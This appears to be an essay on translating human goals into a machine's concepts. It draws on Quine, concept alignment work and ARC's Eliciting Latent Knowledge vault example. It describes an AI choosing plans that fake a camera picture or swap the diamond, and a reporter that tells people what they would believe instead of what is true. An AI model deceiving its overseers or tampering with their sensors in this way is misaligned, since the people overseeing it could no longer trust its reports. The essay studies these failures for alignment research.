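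Errors in extending a word to new cases also do more harm when the word is part of a goal. A linguist's dictionary entry is good if it fails in only one scene out of a thousand. But if a machine's translation of a goal has the same error rate, and the machine compares a million plans, it will misjudge about a thousand of them. If it wrongly counts even one of these as achieving the goal and rates it above every plan that really does, it will choose that plan. Searching for the best plan therefore tends to find the cases where the translation is wrong, which ordinary conversation mostly avoids.

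Agreement among the people who check the machine is also weaker evidence. Suppose each of five inspectors is deceived by one fake diamond in ten. If their mistakes were independent, only one fake in 100,000 would deceive all five. But if they all look for the same features, they may all be deceived by the same one in ten. Their agreement shows how the picture looks to people, but it does little to show that the machine's term covers the same things as theirs. Inspectors using different instruments, such as a scale and a thermal probe, would be more useful than five more people looking at the same picture.

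### Matching concepts before values

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and machines need the same concepts before anyone can try to give them the same values. Young children think that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. A child and an adult may both want to share the juice fairly and still disagree about who has more. Rane and colleagues also mention an image classifier that learned to label pictures with snow in the background "wolf".

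They motivate this with a well-known version of Quine's example, in which "gavagai" might mean a rabbit, a brief stage in a rabbit's life or an undetached part of a rabbit. These readings seem less dangerous for goals than the wolf classifier. If a translator reinterprets "rabbit" as "undetached rabbit part" and adjusts words like "same" and "how many" to compensate, the machine acts just as before. But if the translator changed only the noun, a machine told to have as many rabbits as possible might try to increase the number of rabbit parts, perhaps by breeding fewer but larger rabbits.

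They propose teaching a system words first, then tying the words to sight, touch and other senses, with continual adjustment in conversation, as happens between people. They consider current training on human feedback insufficient. People rank examples of a system's behaviour and training adjusts the system to match their rankings, but nobody knows how this affects its concepts.

*Concept Alignment* is a position paper with no experiments. Adding senses should help, because a system that can pick up a china rabbit can discover that it is not a rabbit, so some bridges that fit all the photographs will fail. But one of the paper's concrete aims is communication with machines that is "functionally equivalent" to communication among people. Two bridges that have led to equally smooth conversations so far would both meet that aim, yet they might still differ on the next case.

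Training on human similarity judgments, as in the AligNet work, is one way to put the idea into practice. In the stones example, it changes the starting odds between "green" and "grue", which more stones of the familiar sort cannot do. If training led the machine to encode each word in 5 bits, the odds would be even and one informative stone would shift them. I think this makes it one of the more promising proposals, but it has worked for some categories and not for others. People also judge the similarity of pictures by what the pictures show, so they would put a good fake diamond next to a real one. A system that learned this standard perfectly would have learned what looks like a diamond to people, but someone who wants a diamond guarded cares whether the stone is real.

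### Defining the goal by human verdicts

Another way is to let the machine keep its own concepts and define the goal by what people would say. The vault then counts as safe if a person who looked would say that the diamond is still there. De Blanc had already objected to defining an agent's goal by its own sensory inputs, a similar idea, because designers care about changes in the world and any signal is only a proxy for those changes.

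*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), works through the example in detail. A machine controls a vault that contains a diamond. It includes a *predictor*, a network that takes a video of the room and a sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The machine searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people, but it might find a sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera.

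The predictor must somehow represent the tampering, or it could not predict the resulting video. So the engineers attach a *reporter*, a second network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?". They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. ARC considers two reporters this training might produce. The *direct translator* finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

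| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | yes | yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it in view of the camera | no | no |
| A skilled thief takes it and fakes the picture | no | yes |

People can be sure only of cases like those in the first two rows, so training cannot distinguish the reporters. If the people labelling the cases make mistakes, training even favours the human simulator, which copies their mistakes. ARC claims only that nobody has shown that training wouldn't produce the human simulator.

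Quine's stimulus meaning treats a good dummy rabbit like a real one. By that measure, the human simulator translates "There's a diamond" perfectly, because it answers yes to exactly the videos that would prompt a person to say yes. That would satisfy a linguist but not the diamond's owner, who cares about what people would say if they opened the vault and tested the stone, and about stones that nobody will ever test.

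ARC tried improving the examples. A person could secretly tamper with the vault and then label the result, so that a reporter that imitates an observer gives wrong answers in training. But the saboteur only uses tricks that humans understand. If the camera has 100 known weaknesses, an observer might think of three and miss the one that the saboteur used. A reporter that imitates a more thorough observer could check all 100 and get every answer right in training. It would still miss a trick that relied on physics no human knows.

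They also tried penalising the human simulator for features of its design:

- It has to contain a whole human world model, while the direct translator needs only the links between the two models, so a preference for simplicity might favour translation. But those links grow with the predictor. If simulating a person takes 10,000 bits whatever the predictor's size, and translation takes 1,000 bits for a small predictor and 50,000 for a large one, simplicity favours the wrong reporter for the large one. A contributor to the online discussion *implications of automated ontology identification* makes the same point.
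- It needs the whole predicted video, which the predictor computes last, so one could penalise reporters that rely on late computations. But what people will believe may be settled first. A thief might fix the camera and only then decide whether to steal the diamond, and a reporter could answer "yes, it's there" as soon as the camera is fixed.
- It ignores most of the predictor's internal state, so one could reward reporters whose answers depend on more of that state. ARC's *ELK prize results* give a way round this. A bad reporter can use the internal state as a source of random numbers, to pick one of the situations that a person would think consistent with the video.

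Penalising slow reporters did better, because the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, while the simulator must do its own reasoning about the video. ARC found a counterexample to this too, but could not rule out that some set of training questions would be hard enough to give the direct translator the advantage.

### Reading the machine's internal representations

Quine's linguist had only behaviour to go on, but an engineer can record every number in a network, change some of them, and rerun the same input as often as she likes. The obvious use for this extra evidence is to find the internal pattern that goes with the diamond and define the goal by that pattern.

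*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) describes training a small classifier, called a *probe*, to find patterns inside a language model that track the truth even when the model's answers are false. This could work where questioning the model fails, but someone has to supply the probe with examples whose answers are known. If one internal pattern tracks where the diamond is and another tracks what people would believe about its location, both fit those examples, and the engineer faces the same choice as before.

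She also has to decide what counts as finding a concept in the network. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares her position to that of Quine's linguist. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), one interpretation may fit many different mechanisms, and one mechanism may fit many interpretations at different levels of detail. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) finds that most current attempts to explain networks try to infer structures that the recorded computations do not uniquely determine.

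Statisticians call a problem *non-identifiable* when several explanations predict the same data, so that no amount of such data can single one out. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (Takahashi, 2026) restates Quine's indeterminacy of translation in these terms. An earlier paper, *Why Conclusions Diverge from the Same Observations* (Takahashi, 2026), distinguishes two ways in which people who see the same things can come to disagree. They may have the same world model but use it differently, for example by looking further ahead. Or their habitual ways of using it may affect what they pay attention to and learn from, until their world models differ as well. A machine could diverge from us in the second way even if it began with our concepts.

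Takahashi does not aim for agreement between world models. He wants each to be able to process what comes from the other, and he measures what a translation loses:

ΔI = I(T; Y) − I(T′; Y)

Y is what the sender is trying to convey, T is the sender's representation, T′ is the translated one, and I is the number of bits a representation gives about Y. Suppose an English speaker sorts cloths, half green and half blue. Her word for each cloth's colour gives 1 bit. The Himba word *burou* covers both colours and gives 0 bits, so the translation loses 1 bit.

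This measure is useful, but it does not detect the problem with the stones. Among green and blue stones examined before the date, "grue" gives the same 1 bit as "green", so the measured loss is zero. After the date, a machine that keeps track of it could still work out the colour of every stone. It would lose no information but still collect the wrong stones, because the goal is attached to the wrong term. Takahashi leaves empirical tests of the theory to later work.

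Treating the problem as non-identifiability suggests collecting data that better distinguishes between explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends asking richer questions and reporting every explanation that still fits the data, instead of an arbitrary one. An engineer with two candidate bridges can use the network to search for scenes where they give different answers, and then ask people about those scenes, whereas a linguist has to wait for such a scene to turn up. But the engineer's search distinguishes only between bridges the engineer has thought of, and only on scenes that people can judge correctly.

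It would not satisfy Quine, who thought that rival translation manuals could pass every possible test. This matters less for a goal, because if two bridges never lead the machine to act differently, nobody has a reason to care which one it uses.

### Teaching people the machine's concepts

Most of these proposals try to make the machine's concepts more like people's, but people could also learn the machine's concepts. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, and used example positions to teach them to four grandmasters. The grandmasters became better at finding the program's moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. So people can learn some concepts that a machine developed without copying human games. But chess is an easy case, because the grandmasters and the program see the same board and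 agree on what counts as winning.

John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people need new words for machine concepts. They showed that one can add a new word to a language model and train it so that the word controls some feature of the answers, such as their length. A person then learns the word's meaning from its effects, as she learned "red". She has to extend the word from the examples she has seen to new ones as the machine does, so this too requires shared standards of similarity, though only for the examples that people see.

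ARC considered more ambitious versions. In one, people use AI assistants to speed up science until their own world model includes everything in the predictor's. ARC worries that training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why. In another, people simply adopt the world model that predicts best. They would then have the machine's knowledge, but that model may have no term for "diamond", and they would face the crisis that de Blanc described and have to translate their own goal.

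ARC still thought the right correspondence between such a model and everyday things might be obvious once people had the model in front of them, as the solution to a puzzle often is. But ARC wanted a description of how people would recognise it. People recognise a good translation partly because it extends to new cases as they expect, and that expectation comes from their own similarity standards.

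### Systems raised on human language

Most of the difficult cases above involve machines whose concepts developed apart from ours. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and there is a good argument that they will rarely confuse "green" with "grue".

Training a language model consists largely of reducing the number of bits it needs to encode text that people write. A word that the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one that it gives 1/1,024 takes 10 bits. People write that emeralds are green far more often than that they are grue, so a model trained on their sentences will give "green" the shorter code. The example of the stones needed the code lengths to be swapped, and training pushes them back towards the human ones. The argument extends to less artificial cases, since people's writing also reflects which things they group together. This may be why Gemini 2.5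 Pro compared different kinds of thing much as people do.

Unlike De Blanc's agent, which had nobody to ask, such a system can also talk with a person. Before it acts, she can ask it whether a china rabbit counts as a rabbit, or which of two places in the corridor it would go to. If the answer is wrong, she can correct it, much as an informant corrects a linguist.

ARC's report allows for much of this. It looks for any case in which a proposal would fail, however unlikely, so its counterexamples are not forecasts. ARC thought language models might mostly use human concepts, and thought it unlikely that a machine would simply have a different theory of physics from ours. But it also thought the models might do some of their thinking in quite alien ways, and it worried most about messy differences that people might not even recognise as concepts. ARC was unsure whether matching the two world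 models made up 5 or 50 per cent of the remaining difficulty of getting honest answers. Its summary nevertheless calls this matching the core difficulty the report discusses.

The optimistic argument has two weak points. It relies on the code lengths of words, but the machine's actions may depend on internal terms that have no words. The more serious problem is that a model learning from text learns to predict what people say, which is what the human simulator does. If a thief has faked the camera picture, a person watching the video would probably write "the diamond is there." A model with exactly our concept of "diamond" could still give that answer, because it would be predicting what a person would write rather than reporting whether the diamond is there.

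I expect translating a goal into these systems to be fairly easy when people can soon check the results, as with sorting stones or counting rabbits. The systems start with standards close to ours, and people will correct many of the remaining mistakes. Translation is harder when the goal depends on facts people cannot check, because nobody can correct a mistake that looks like success. The text a model learns from also helps least in these cases, since people have written little about situations they could not recognise.
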